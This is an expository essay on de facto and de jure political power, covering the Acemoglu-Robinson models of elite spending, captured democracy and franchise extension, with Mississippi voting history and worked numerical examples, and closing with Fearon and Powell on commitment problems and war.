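# De facto and de jure power, and whether institutions follow the distribution of power

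## The two kinds of power and how they can be measured

*De jure* political power comes from formal rules, such as a constitution that lets a president issue decrees or an electoral law that gives a citizen a vote. *De facto* political power comes from wealth, force, numbers and the ability to act together, regardless of the formal rules. The same people often hold both. Many writers have long argued that when different people hold them, the formal rules last only while de facto power supports them, and groups that gain de facto power rewrite the rules. Other writers hold that rules, and people's respect for them, have an influence of their own.

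Voting in Mississippi after the American Civil War shows how far de facto power can differ from de jure power. In 1867 almost 70 percent of the state's Black voting-age population was registered to vote, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting in Mississippi* (1965). In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred every state from denying the vote on account of race, and Congress readmitted Mississippi to the Union on condition that it never amend its constitution to take the vote from citizens who then had it. In 1875 local Democratic clubs announced that no Black man who voted Republican could hope for work the next year, and armed men stopped people on their way to register. In 1890 a convention of 133 white delegates and one Black delegate, in a state almost 58 percent Black, wrote a new constitution with a two-dollar poll tax and a test. The applicant had to read a section of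 the state constitution that the registrar picked, or else understand or interpret it when he heard it. By 1892 under 6 percent of the Black voting-age population was registered. The share was still under 7 percent in 1964, although the Fifteenth Amendment had remained in force.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968) records that Black voter registration in Mississippi then rose to 59.8 percent in less than three years. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended literacy tests and sent federal examiners into the counties to list voters themselves, where earlier acts had relied on slow lawsuits. De facto power alone cannot explain the change, because the Act was itself a formal rule, and the Fifteenth Amendment empowers Congress to enforce its terms. The amendment protected almost nobody in Mississippi for some seventy years, but it gave the more powerful federal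 government a legal ground for intervening.

### Definitions, and two problems behind them

Most current work takes its vocabulary from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson and the political scientist James Robinson. Their 2005 paper, *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, uses the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". Economic institutions are the rules that govern property, labour, contracts and entry into trades. Political institutions determine who may make collective decisions and within what limits, and they differ, for example, between an absolute and a constitutional monarchy. De jure power is the power these political institutions assign. A group has de facto power if it can revolt, hire mercenaries, win over the army or stage costly protests. Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and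 Institutional Persistence* (2006) adds lobbying and bribery, so a planter who bribes a legislator is using de facto power even if every vote in the chamber is lawful.

Acemoglu and colleagues use Chile as their standard illustration. Salvador Allende won the presidency with a plurality of the vote, and the constitution gave him wide powers. In 1973 the army under General Pinochet overthrew him and reversed his economic policies. Pinochet had pushed one constitution aside, yet in 1980 he rewrote it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that he did so because de facto power does not last. The coup had come during a world economic crisis, with encouragement from Washington, when Pinochet's side could marginalise its opponents within the army. He could not count on those conditions recurring, and a constitution might outlast them.

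De facto power is short-lived mainly because of the collective action problem. Members of a group would all gain from a joint effort, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. A medieval peasant who joined a revolt risked his life, while a neighbour who stayed at home would enjoy the same lower dues if it succeeded. Peasants did sometimes revolt, but a group that has organised one revolt may not be able to organise another. Small groups whose members each have a large stake find it easier to act together.

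A commitment problem arises when both sides would like to rely on a promise, but one of them will later be able, and will want, to break it. Suppose a medieval king offers merchants secure property in return for taxes on their growing trade. Both would be richer if he kept his word. But he can still seize their goods, and the merchants know this because kings have often defaulted on their debts, so they do not invest. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) assumes that an elite cannot create rules to constrain its own future actions, because it can always change the rules. This is a common starting assumption in such models, not a finding, and much of the dispute over whether law can constrain the powerful depends on this assumption.

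The same problem also arises in reverse. Losers from a reform could in principle accept compensation, but they may have no way to make the winners pay once they have given up their power. Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana offers rare testimony. After the coup of 1966, one of his economic advisers said Nkrumah had told him he would stop African businesses from growing because they would become a rival power. An adviser to a fallen ruler is not a neutral witness, but Nkrumah did cap the size of Ghanaian-owned firms while admitting foreign businessmen, who posed no political threat at home.

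### The loop

Acemoglu and colleagues join these pieces into a system that runs from one period to the next:

1. Today's political institutions determine who has de jure power. Today's distribution of resources determines who has de facto power.
2. The two kinds of power together decide today's economic institutions.
3. Economic institutions shape growth, and also who will own what tomorrow.
4. The same combined power decides tomorrow's political institutions, and the cycle starts again.

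Kenya is an example of the loop, in an account based on work by the political scientist Robert Bates. The British used force and colonial law to give settlers land that had belonged to Africans. Independence changed de jure power dramatically, but 80 percent of the former white highlands remained large farms. Large farmers are few and can organise, and Kenya's won high crop prices from the state, while scattered smallholders in Ghana and Zambia did badly. The land distribution created under colonial rule therefore continued to produce de facto power after independence. However, the ruling party might have favoured farmers anyway, because farming also mattered in the home areas of the Kikuyu, an ethnic group with close ties to the party.

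Those in power choose rules that keep them rich, and their wealth helps keep them in power. This loop mostly sustains itself. Change comes from shocks, such as a new technology or trade route, that enrich or strengthen other people.

De facto power depends on a group's resources and on whether it can organise. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that they have no satisfactory theory of when groups organise, so they concentrate on resources. In their system, political institutions and the distribution of resources are in principle enough to determine everything else, but without a theory of organisation the account largely takes revolutions as given.

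### Older versions

The idea is centuries older than its current vocabulary. James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), argued that the form of government follows the ownership of land. If one man holds about three quarters of the land, the result is absolute monarchy; if the nobility and clergy hold that share, a mixed monarchy; if the land is spread among the people, a commonwealth. A government that goes against this balance survives only by force, and not for long. He allowed that in trading cities such as Genoa, money could count as land does elsewhere. Harrington also saw the reverse effect. A law that fixes who may own land keeps the government fixed too, and in his account the English monarchy began to weaken once a statute let nobles sell their estates. Karl Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), gave relations of production the role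 Harrington had given land. He argued that a "legal and political superstructure" rises on the economic structure and changes with it "sooner or later", but he set no time limit, so the timing cannot be checked. The 2005 loop gives politics a larger role than Marx did, since political institutions help determine the economic ones. Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" (1911), as Acemoglu and Robinson use it, holds that those who replace the old rulers, sometimes with a popular mandate, keep the institutions of privilege because they now benefit from them.

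### The case for rules

An institution can last for reasons other than the power behind it. Acemoglu and Robinson list several: people learn conventions from those around them, have made investments that a change would destroy, or cannot all switch at once, as with the QWERTY keyboard. They reply that these reasons explain why a particular arrangement persists, but in much of the world particular arrangements keep changing while the broad pattern stays the same. Robinson (2008), in *How Institutions Change Over Time*, notes that the Dominican Republic had fifteen constitutions between 1844 and 1896.

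A more direct challenge to the distinction is that rules themselves command obedience. Thomas Hobbes wrote that law is only words and paper without the hands and swords of men. Harrington answered that a cannon is only cold iron without a gunner, and that an army has a belly and goes where someone can feed it. He also distinguished authority, which rests on qualities of mind such as prudence, from power, which rests on riches. *Power and Leadership* (2018) similarly argues that the public confers authority on laws and offices as well as on persons, which limits what leaders can do. This is a conceptual framework, not a measurement, but it identifies a way in which de facto power can depend on de jure power. Pinochet's guns gave him power because soldiers followed orders, and soldiers follow orders partly because they accept a chain of command that rules have established. Another theory derives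 binding law from self-interest alone, by treating law as a signal that scattered citizens use to know when to resist together.

People can also value formal status for its own sake. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models elites who value international recognition of their state regardless of what the state can do. In the model, more recognition can weaken their incentive to build a working administration. The paper assumes this desire for recognition, so it does not show how common it is.

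Better evidence comes from cases where the rules changed but the distribution of wealth had little time to change. Colombia's coffee growers were small and numerous, the kind of group that usually loses in politics, but two parties competed for their votes and policy favoured them. Policy turned against them during five years of military rule in the 1950s, then favoured them again when democracy returned in 1958. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this in support of their framework, and it fits, since de jure power is one of the framework's two kinds of power. The case is hard to reconcile with any claim that de jure power merely reflects de facto power.

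*Political Institutions and Comparative Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2015) reports an estimate that a country which moves from autocracy to democracy ends up with about 20 percent higher GDP per capita over roughly 30 years. That gap should not exist if formal rules had no effect. But the measure counts a country as democratic only if it holds free and fair elections with universal suffrage. Mississippi in 1900 would have failed that test even though the Fifteenth Amendment was in force, so the estimate reflects the effect of rules that people could actually use.

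### The circularity objection

To test whether institutions follow power, we have to measure power separately from the institutions it is supposed to explain. At one point Acemoglu and colleagues write that the choice of economic institutions depends on "who is able to get their way – who has political power". Taken literally, this defines power by the outcome. The claim that institutions follow power would then be true by definition, and no event could count against it.

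After the Black Death, serfdom (the legal condition that bound peasants to a lord's land) declined in England, while lords in Eastern Europe tightened it. One account is that the Eastern lords had relatively more power, but this explains nothing if the only evidence of their power is that they won. For England, the same account cites the strong local institutions of peasant communities, which are the right sort of evidence because they could be observed before serfdom declined.

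The concept of de facto power makes it even harder to disprove the theory that institutions follow the distribution of power. If a country widens the vote and economic policy changes, the theory's supporters can say that power shifted. If policy stays the same, they can say that the old elite gained enough de facto power to make up for what it lost in law, a possibility that Acemoglu and Robinson have modelled formally. Both results fit the theory unless somebody has measured the elite's wealth, organisation or spending separately.

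Acemoglu and colleagues avoid a related tautology by defining "good" economic institutions as secure property rights and fairly equal access to resources for a broad section of society, rather than as whatever institutions produce growth. Researchers can avoid the same problem when they study power by measuring it before the outcome, using something other than the outcome, and saying in advance what result would count as a failure of the theory.

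### Measures that do not depend on the outcome

| Measure | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The scarcity of labour, and so what workers can demand | Rules that tie workers down also lower wages, so the outcome leaks into the measure |
| Trade volumes | The wealth of merchants | Under a royal monopoly the profits go to the crown |
| Holdings of land and capital | The means to pay for soldiers, lobbying or bribes | Owners may fail to act together |
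| Riots, strikes and revolts | The ability to organise, and the threat of worse | Harsh repression, or a threat that everybody believes, leaves nothing to count |
| Troops, weapons and national output | What a state could win by force | Allies and the will to fight do not appear in the totals |

Army sizes come closest to measuring de facto power directly. The Dutch, in revolt against the Habsburgs, had 20,000 men in 1588 and 77,000 by 1629, 50 percent more than the Spanish army of Flanders. Counts of violence are a much worse measure. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights observed that in the American South, intimidation by violence became less and less necessary as legal devices and economic dependence took over. A researcher who counted attacks would have wrongly concluded that white power was declining when it was becoming secure.

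Counting office-holders does not work well either. *Patronage and power in rural India* (2022) found that only about 46 percent of rural elites had ever held a local government seat or a party post, so a list of office-holders would miss more than half of them, though half of the elite households had relatives in influential positions. Whether the rich seek office may also depend on the quality of political institutions. *Institutional Quality and the Wealth of Autocrats* (2021) found that wealthier autocrats tend to come to power where those institutions are worst. It suggests that the rich there seek office to protect their fortunes, whereas Bill Gates can rely on American courts and property law. If so, a rich person outside government may lack power or may simply not need office to protect their wealth.

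Even with good measures of power, researchers need a method for testing causes, and each method has limits. A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which assumption it depends on, but not that it ever happened. Comparative history examines places that met the same shock and ended up differently, which rules out the shock as a full explanation. With few cases and many differences between them, it is harder to tell which difference mattered. Statistics can estimate an average effect across many places, provided the researcher deals with reverse causality (growth may bring democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that recessions often precede it) and with omitted causes that drive both. One remedy is an instrument, which shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. To study the effect of state presence in Colombian towns, for example,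 Acemoglu, Robinson and a co-author used the location of colonial officials in 1794 and of royal roads that have since vanished. The data cannot prove that an instrument affects the outcome in no other way. Case studies can recover who paid whom, who threatened whom and what the participants thought they were doing, but not how typical the case is. Experiments can assign power at random, which never happens in history, so they are the cleanest test of a single link, such as whether people break a promise once they become the stronger side. But the participants are usually strangers who interact for an hour, with no armed force and little at stake.

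## Models in which the powerful undo a change in the law

An elite that loses its legal privileges can spend more on lobbyists, bribes or armed men. If it spends enough, workers may gain the vote and still earn the same low wages. Acemoglu and Robinson modeled this in 2006, with the American South after the Civil War in mind. Their model has two groups and a single period, and it can be solved exactly for how much the elite will spend.

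### The one-period model

A few landowners face many workers, and the only thing to be decided is which rules govern the labour market. Under competitive rules, workers earn the full value of what they produce and landowners make no profit. Under repressive rules, landowners hold wages down and each gains a rent, R.

Each landowner chooses how much to spend on the group's political power. If their total spending is S and each unit of spending buys φ units of power, the landowners' power is φS. The workers spend nothing, because there are too many of them to overcome the collective action problem. Their power is a random amount, ω, which reflects how well they happen to organise, plus their de jure power, η, if the country is a democracy. The landowners spend before ω is determined, and the stronger side then chooses the rules.

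Let F(x) be the probability that ω is no greater than x, and let f(x) be the rate at which that probability rises at x. Without democracy the landowners win with probability F(φS). In a democracy they must also overcome the bonus, so they win with probability F(φS − η). Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two first-order conditions:

- Without democracy: φ × f(φS) × R = 1
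- With democracy: φ × f(φS − η) × R = 1

The left side is the gain from one more unit of spending. That unit buys φ units of power, each unit of power raises the chance of winning by f, and winning is worth R to the landowner who pays. The right side is the cost, which is always one.

Since φ and R are the same in both equations, f must be too. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that f falls steadily, so it takes any given value only once, and φS − η in the democracy must equal φS in the nondemocracy. The landowners therefore spend η/φ more under democracy, which buys exactly enough power to cancel the bonus, and their chance of winning stays the same.

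No landowner needs to intend this result. Each one spends on power until more of it is no longer worth the price, and the vote doesn't change that price or what they gain from power.

### A worked example

Suppose ω follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its density is f(x) = e^(−x) and the workers are usually weak but occasionally very strong. Let the rent be 5 per landowner, let one unit of spending buy one unit of power, and let the democratic bonus be 1.

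Without democracy, the landowners spend until 5e^(−S) = 1, where S is their total spending. They therefore spend the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61, and win with probability 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In a democracy they spend 2.61, one unit more, and still win with probability 0.8, so the workers gain nothing from the vote.

If the rent falls to 2.5, the landowners' chance of winning falls to 0.6 under either regime, provided they spend. But democracy now has a second equilibrium, in which no landowner spends anything and the workers always win. The first unit of spending only cancels the bonus, so a landowner acting alone would have to spend 1.92 for a 0.6 chance of gaining 2.5. That chance is worth only 1.5, so he will not spend unless he expects others to share the cost. With two or more landowners, either outcome can last, depending on what they expect of one another.

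At a rent of 5, the no-spending outcome is no longer possible, because a lone landowner would spend 2.61 for an expected gain of 4. It is possible only when the rent is below about 3.15 or the bonus is large enough, which at a rent of 5 means above about 2.39. The offset result can therefore fail when the rent is too small, or the legal change too large, for any landowner to start spending alone. Even then, it can hold if landowners trust each other to contribute.

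The table adds a reform that makes money less effective in democratic politics, for example by protecting voters from threats.

| Case | Total spending without democracy | Total spending with democracy | Elite's chance of winning without democracy | Elite's chance of winning with democracy, if it spends | Can no-spending last in a democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.61 | 2.61 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
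| Rent halved | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Spending half as effective in a democracy | 1.61 | 3.83 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Both changes | 0.92 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

With both changes, the landowners keep spending in a democracy only if there are at least five of them to share the cost. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson recommend changing several things at once. Giving people the vote may do little by itself, but it can do a lot when combined with measures that reduce the rent and limit what anyone can gain through money or force.

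### Repeating the contest

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, extended the model to an infinite number of periods. The winner of each contest chooses the current labour rules and whether the next period will be democratic. Landowners therefore fight for today's rent plus the future advantage of living without democracy. That combined prize is the same whichever regime they start from, so extra spending again cancels the bonus. The country moves back and forth between democracy and dictatorship, but repressive labour rules are equally likely in both, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

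In this version, workers can also buy power but choose not to. Suppose repression transfers 50 units a year from 1,000 workers to ten landowners. Each landowner gains 5 and each worker loses 0.05, so a contribution that is worthwhile for a landowner would make no sense for a worker. Landowners also free-ride on each other. If all ten acted together, they would spend 3.91 without democracy and win 98 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

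Oddly, a larger democratic bonus can make the elite more likely to win, because landowners must then spend more to resist democracy and so try harder to avoid it. The effect is small in the worked example. With ten landowners who value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, doubling the bonus raises their chance of winning from 0.804 to 0.807.

Democracy can become permanent if the bonus is large enough. Acemoglu and Robinson's condition is that the bonus outweighs even the workers' worst luck, so a small contribution gains a landowner nothing. The worked example suggests that this condition is too weak. At a rent of 5, a small contribution still gains a landowner nothing, but a large one is worth its cost, so the landowners keep spending.

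Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that exact invariance also depends on convenient assumptions. Spending must be equally effective in both regimes, each extra unit must cost the same as the last, and democracy must add a fixed amount to the workers' power. If each unit costs more than the last, the offset is only partial, though it can be nearly complete. For example, if each of ten landowners pays θ + θ²/2 to contribute θ, their chance of winning is 0.77 without democracy and 0.75 with it. The claim that elites push back against a loss of legal power therefore depends much less on these assumptions than the claim that they cancel it exactly.

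When spending is less effective in a democracy, the current regime affects the next one. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 from the third row of the table, a dictatorship becomes a democracy with probability 0.2 and a democracy survives with probability 0.4, so the country is democratic a quarter of the time in the long run. Under invariance it would be democratic a fifth of the time. The longer working paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006), finds a similar pattern through a different mechanism. In its model, an elite that returns to power needs time to reverse the economic changes made under democracy. The elite therefore loses more from democracy and fights harder to prevent it.

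### Captured democracy

In the model so far, the elite either wins everything or loses everything. The 2008 article adds a threshold, because in practice it is often easier to bend a labour law than to abolish elections. Landowners who are slightly stronger than the workers can set the labour rules, but they need a larger margin to end democracy. The workers likewise need a larger margin to end a dictatorship.

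The result is a captured democracy, which survives in form while its economic institutions continue to favour the elite. With ten landowners, the same discounting and a threshold of 1.5, landowners get repressive rules 82 percent of the time under democracy and 80 percent of the time without it. Under democracy, they are strong enough to abolish it only 18 percent of the time. Workers earn slightly less under democracy.

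This happens because a dictatorship already has a safety margin, so a little more spending rarely decides whether it survives. In a democracy, a little more spending is more likely to carry the landowners over the threshold, so they spend more, and the same spending also wins them the labour rules.

Wages alone would not lead workers in this model to defend democracy, so Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it also provides public services workers value enough to choose it. The finding that repression is *more* likely under democracy also requires larger values of ω to be steadily less likely. Without that assumption, democracy may be only partly captured, with repression possible but no more likely than under dictatorship.

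Villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra may be a real case. The lecture *Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies* (Acemoglu, 2019) draws on research there by Anderson, François and Kotwal. Elections are free, with little fraud or coercion, and villagers generally believe that the process works. Yet landowners from the leading caste, the Marathas, dominate local politics and often undermine programmes for the poor. Where they dominate, wages are lower even though the land is more productive and profits are higher, so low productivity cannot explain the low wages. But the research compares villages with one another, and it does not show what happened when any of them first became democratic.

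### When new rulers keep the old rules

In all these models, the same landowners survive every change of regime. Under Michels's iron law of oligarchy, by contrast, new rulers govern under the same rules.

Suppose whoever governs can choose open rules, which bring him no rent, or closed rules, which bring him a rent R and make him harder to remove. He will choose closed rules whenever R is positive, whether he inherited his position or led the revolt against the previous ruler. A popular mandate changes his choice only if the people who gave it can still punish him. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe as examples.

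The two mechanisms need different remedies. Confiscating the old families' estates would weaken an elite that buys its influence, but it would do little against the iron law if the new rulers could take over the estates, because whoever governed would still receive the rent.

One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to identify the rulers. The working paper cites genealogical research which found that 48 Central American presidents, 25 of them in Costa Rica, descended from a single sixteenth-century conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. That looks like the same elite keeping power, although one man can have many descendants after four centuries. Liberia fits both mechanisms at different times, first with a new elite and then with the same elite keeping power. Freed slaves from America arrived in the 1820s, became an elite over the local population, and dominated politics through one party from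 1877 until a coup in 1980. They kept control through extreme electoral fraud, so Liberia provides little evidence of what a real vote would have changed.

The 2008 article left for future research a single model that would combine the two mechanisms and explain when elites survive, when only their rules survive, and when institutions really change. In 2019, Acemoglu acknowledged that the theory of elite spending still could not explain why Congo and Ethiopia had one bad ruler after another, or why inequality re-emerged in Bolivia.

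### Testing the assumptions

*A small elite.* In the worked example, dividing the same 50 units of rent among twenty landowners instead of ten halves each one's share and lowers their chance of winning to 0.6. With more than fifty landowners, none of them spends anything. Contrary to this pattern, Maratha landowners in Maharashtra dominate where they are more numerous, partly because the caste votes as a block. They also dominate where they own more land, as the model would predict. Being numerous can evidently help an elite that has strong social ties and needs votes. The model leaves this out because its elite gets nothing from elections.

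In the model, how well workers organise each year is a matter of luck, and organising well one year does not help them the next. But unions, parties and associations last. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), a later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, gives society's own power a much larger part, as *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) notes in a commentary on their work. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) offers some statistical support for this. It found that a stronger civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties all go with more democracy, most strongly where democracy is weakest. That last pattern may be partly due to the democracy index, which has a maximum and compresses differences near the top. The study measures democracy, not wages, so it cannot show that organised citizens get better economic rules.

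Elites can destroy organisations too. Colombia's Unión Patriótica won 14 seats in the national legislature and 23 mayoralties in 1986. Killers wiped the party out within two years. Amnesty International reported that more than 500 members had been murdered, most likely with the involvement of some people in the army and government. Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as an example of de facto power. In their formal model, however, the elite can win a contest and end democracy but cannot damage the workers' ability to organise in later periods.

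The model has a single issue and a united elite, since landowners all want low wages and have no rivals except the workers. *Escaping the trap of 'blocking'* (2016) studies a related Acemoglu–Robinson model with three groups: a ruler, citizens and a competing political group. The ruler may block a new technology that would make the country richer, mainly because it could lead to his replacement. This weakens the advice to reduce rents, because a ruler who mostly fears being replaced may keep resisting reform even when it would cost him little money.

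The assumption that money can buy power is plausible for many places. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (2025) describes oligarchs who pay for media outlets, lobbyists and think tanks, while political competition survives only in form. It draws on earlier writing and does not measure how much influence the money buys. It also describes elections as contests between elite interests. If oligarchs spend against each other, some of their spending cancels out, so the total overstates their power over everyone else.

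The model also leaves out the landowners' wealth, so they can spend as much after ten years of competitive wages as after ten years of repression. In Acemoglu and Robinson's wider theory, current economic rules affect future wealth. Adding that link to the model could make democracy more secure over time, because each period of competitive wages would leave the landowners with less to spend.

Evidence on inequality cannot show how common capture is. Acemoglu reports that democracies raise more tax but have little or no effect on inequality. The weak effect on inequality could arise because the elite regains its power by spending on politics, but there are other possible explanations. Democracy may open skilled jobs to people whom the old regime kept out, as in South Africa after apartheid, which increases inequality among them. The middle class may direct spending to itself, or politicians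 may trade benefits for votes. To distinguish capture from these alternatives, a researcher would need records of what the elite spent on politics before and after the vote. The model predicts that this spending rises wherever the elite offsets its loss of legal power, and that there is none where democracy has become secure.

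## Models in which a shift of power breaks promises

In the models of captured democracy, workers win the vote in a contest and the elite then spends money to regain what power it can. But elites have also extended the vote themselves, to people who would use it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain this as a way to make a promise citizens will believe. An elite that fears a revolt can offer money, but citizens know it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. The franchise, or legal right to vote, lets citizens set the taxes themselves in later years. Acemoglu and Robinson had nineteenth-century Europe in mind, including Britain's Reform Act of 1832.

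### The vote as a lasting promise

The model has a rich elite, which governs at first, and a poor majority, the citizens. The citizens can revolt in some periods, but in others they would lose too much by doing so. At the start of each period, everyone learns which kind of period it is. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, which pays for an equal transfer to everyone. Finally, the citizens decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy's capital before the citizens take the rest. If the citizens have the vote, they set the tax in that period and all later ones.

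The elite cannot simply make one enormous payment, because above a certain tax rate people move their capital into home production, which the state cannot tax. Let T be the most that the citizens can gain from transfers in one period, q the chance that any later period brings a threat of revolt, and β the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit next period. Since the elite pays nothing in calm periods, the most its promises can be worth is:

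T + q × T × β/(1 − β)

Suppose β is 0.9 and T is 20. The promises are then worth 20 + 180q to the citizens. If a revolt would gain them 80, promises are enough to prevent it only when q is at least one third. When q is lower, the elite has to offer something that lasts, such as the vote. If the vote brings the citizens 12 in every period, it is worth 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120, which is more than they would gain from a revolt.

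| Chance that the threat returns (q) | Most that promises are worth | What prevents a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | The vote |
| 0.2 | 56 | The vote, perhaps after a delay |
| 0.5 | 110 | A transfer of 14.5 in each threat period |
| 1 | 200 | A transfer of 8 in every period |

The elite would much rather promise 8 a period for ever, which is worth exactly 80 and would also prevent the revolt. Nobody would believe that promise, so the elite gives up 120 instead. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original version, the elite loses even more from the vote because the voters always take the maximum, here 20 a period.

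Citizens who can often threaten revolt are less likely to get the vote, because the elite will have to keep paying them even without it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century, while Britain and France extended the vote.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) presents a one-round version of the model in which an elite facing a credible revolt extends the vote because it cannot make a binding promise of anything less. If it could, it would never extend the vote. For example, suppose the elite is a tenth of the population, everyone can earn 10, and a revolt would leave everyone with 5. Without binding promises, the elite extends the vote and everyone earns 10. With them, the elite keeps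 power and the two groups split the savings from avoiding a revolt, which leaves each citizen with 7.8 and each member of the elite with 30. The Academy writes that citizens also gain from commitment, but its formulas imply that they do worse than under democracy whenever the threat of revolt is credible.

### Where the franchise model is fragile

In the original paper's Proposition 1, the elite extends the vote at the first threat whenever q is below the threshold. But in the worked example, neither always conceding nor always delaying is stable when q is between one ninth and one third. At q = 0.2, waiting is worth 77 to the citizens if they expect to get the vote at the next threat. A payment of 20 now brings the total to 97, so they accept the delay, and the elite prefers to pay and postpone. If the elite always postpones, however, waiting is worth only 36, the total is 56, and the citizens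 revolt. The elite's choice therefore has to be unpredictable, which leaves some risk of revolt.

In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson revised the proposition. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree, whereas the original model allows only a full extension of the franchise or none.

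The threshold also depends on how the citizens respond to broken promises. In the main version of the model, they look only at the present situation. If they could revolt at the next opportunity to punish an elite that stopped paying, the elite would have a reason to pay in calm periods too. Acemoglu and Robinson find that this lowers the threshold, so promises work in more cases, but does not remove it.

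A more important assumption is that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people become harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. But Mississippi in practice took the vote back from most of its Black voters. Suppose a coup might end the vote in any period and leave the citizens with nothing from then on. If the chance of a coup is above about 1 in 18 per period, the vote is worth less than 80 and no longer prevents a revolt. The vote also fails to prevent one if the elite captures the democracy and leaves the voters with less than 8 a period. The model therefore can't explain why an elite would give citizens de jure power that won't survive a later change in de facto power.

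In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2004) summarises a later version of the model in which coups are possible. The rich can overthrow a democracy during an economic crisis, when a coup costs them less. The poor would like to prevent this by promising low taxes, but they will want to raise taxes again when the crisis ends. Under some conditions, the country then swings between democracy and dictatorship, because neither side can commit to keeping its promises after the crisis.

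Land reform, like the vote, can be a lasting concession. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that South Korea and Taiwan, both fearing communism, used it to avoid early democratization. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. In the model, one large transfer can make the poor rich enough to invest on their own, so inequality stops growing and later threats remain small enough to buy off.

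Citizens in this model have no collective action problem, because rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the gains. In the model of elite spending, by contrast, workers are so numerous that none of them contributes. Each model's result depends on its assumption about whether the majority can organise. In the book that developed the franchise model, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) say they use Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". They also divide governments into democracies and nondemocracies, although no two democracies are exactly alike.

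### The side that is losing power

Citizens who can revolt today know they will probably be weaker tomorrow, so they have a reason to act while they can. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used the same reasoning to explain why a state might start a war that leaves both sides worse off.

Suppose two sides have 1 unit to divide in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. One side would win a war now with probability 0.8, and fighting would lose it 0.1 units whether it wins or not. War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall to 0.3. The rising side, which makes the offers, will then give it only what it could expect from a war, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Even if the rising side hands over the whole unit today, peace is worth only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side, so it fights.

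The rising side expects only 0.3 from this war, so it would gladly promise the declining side 0.5 in the second period. Peace would then be worth 1.5 to the declining side and 0.5 to the rising side. But when the second period came, the rising side would have no reason to give more than 0.2.

If the declining side's chance of winning falls no lower than 0.6, it keeps the peace. Raising the cost of war does not change this threshold. A cost of 0.3 lowers the value of fighting now from 1.5 to 1.3, but it also lowers the value of peace by the same amount, from 1.2 to 1.0, because it weakens the declining side's threat to fight later.

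### How large and how fast

Powell found the same problem in models of revolutions, coups, civil wars and wars between states. His general condition compares a shift in power with what the two sides could save by not fighting:

- An actor's *minmax payoff* is the least it can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. In these models, that usually means what it would get by fighting.
- The *bargaining surplus* is what remains to be divided after each actor has received its minmax payoff.
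- Conflict is unavoidable if, at some point on every peaceful path, an actor's minmax payoff is expected to change in one period by more than the bargaining surplus.

In the two-period example, the two sides have 2 units to divide. The declining side can guarantee itself 1.5 today and the rising side can guarantee itself 0.3, so the surplus is 0.2. If the rising side waits a period, it can guarantee itself 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. This gain of 0.3 exceeds the surplus, so no division of the 2 units can satisfy both sides.

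If the declining side's chance of winning falls below 0.4, war follows no matter which side makes the offers. Between 0.4 and 0.6, whether there is war depends on which side makes them, because a declining side that can set the terms in the second period keeps more of the surplus. Above 0.6, there is peace in either case.

Powell applies the same reasoning to Fearon's model of long civil wars. After several years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength well, so ignorance can't easily explain why the war continues. But if the government is only temporarily weak, rebels may fight on because they expect it to withdraw any concessions it makes now once it recovers.

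Powell also discusses a model of formal rules by Rui de Figueiredo, in which a political party that rarely wins office can protect its policies with procedures that leave everyone worse off but are hard to reverse. A party that expects to govern often can punish a rival for overturning its policies by overturning the rival's. A party that rarely wins cannot, so it adopts the procedures when it gets the chance. De Figueiredo finds support for this in the timing of American states' adoption of the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items. Because the party changes the rules when it expects to lose power, new rules would be a poor guide to who will be powerful later.

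Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extended the argument to two other situations. A state shifts power toward its opponent when it gives up the advantage of striking first or hands over strategically important territory. The paper also identified a cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state may prefer to fight once and remove a threat rather than pay forever for an army large enough to deter it.

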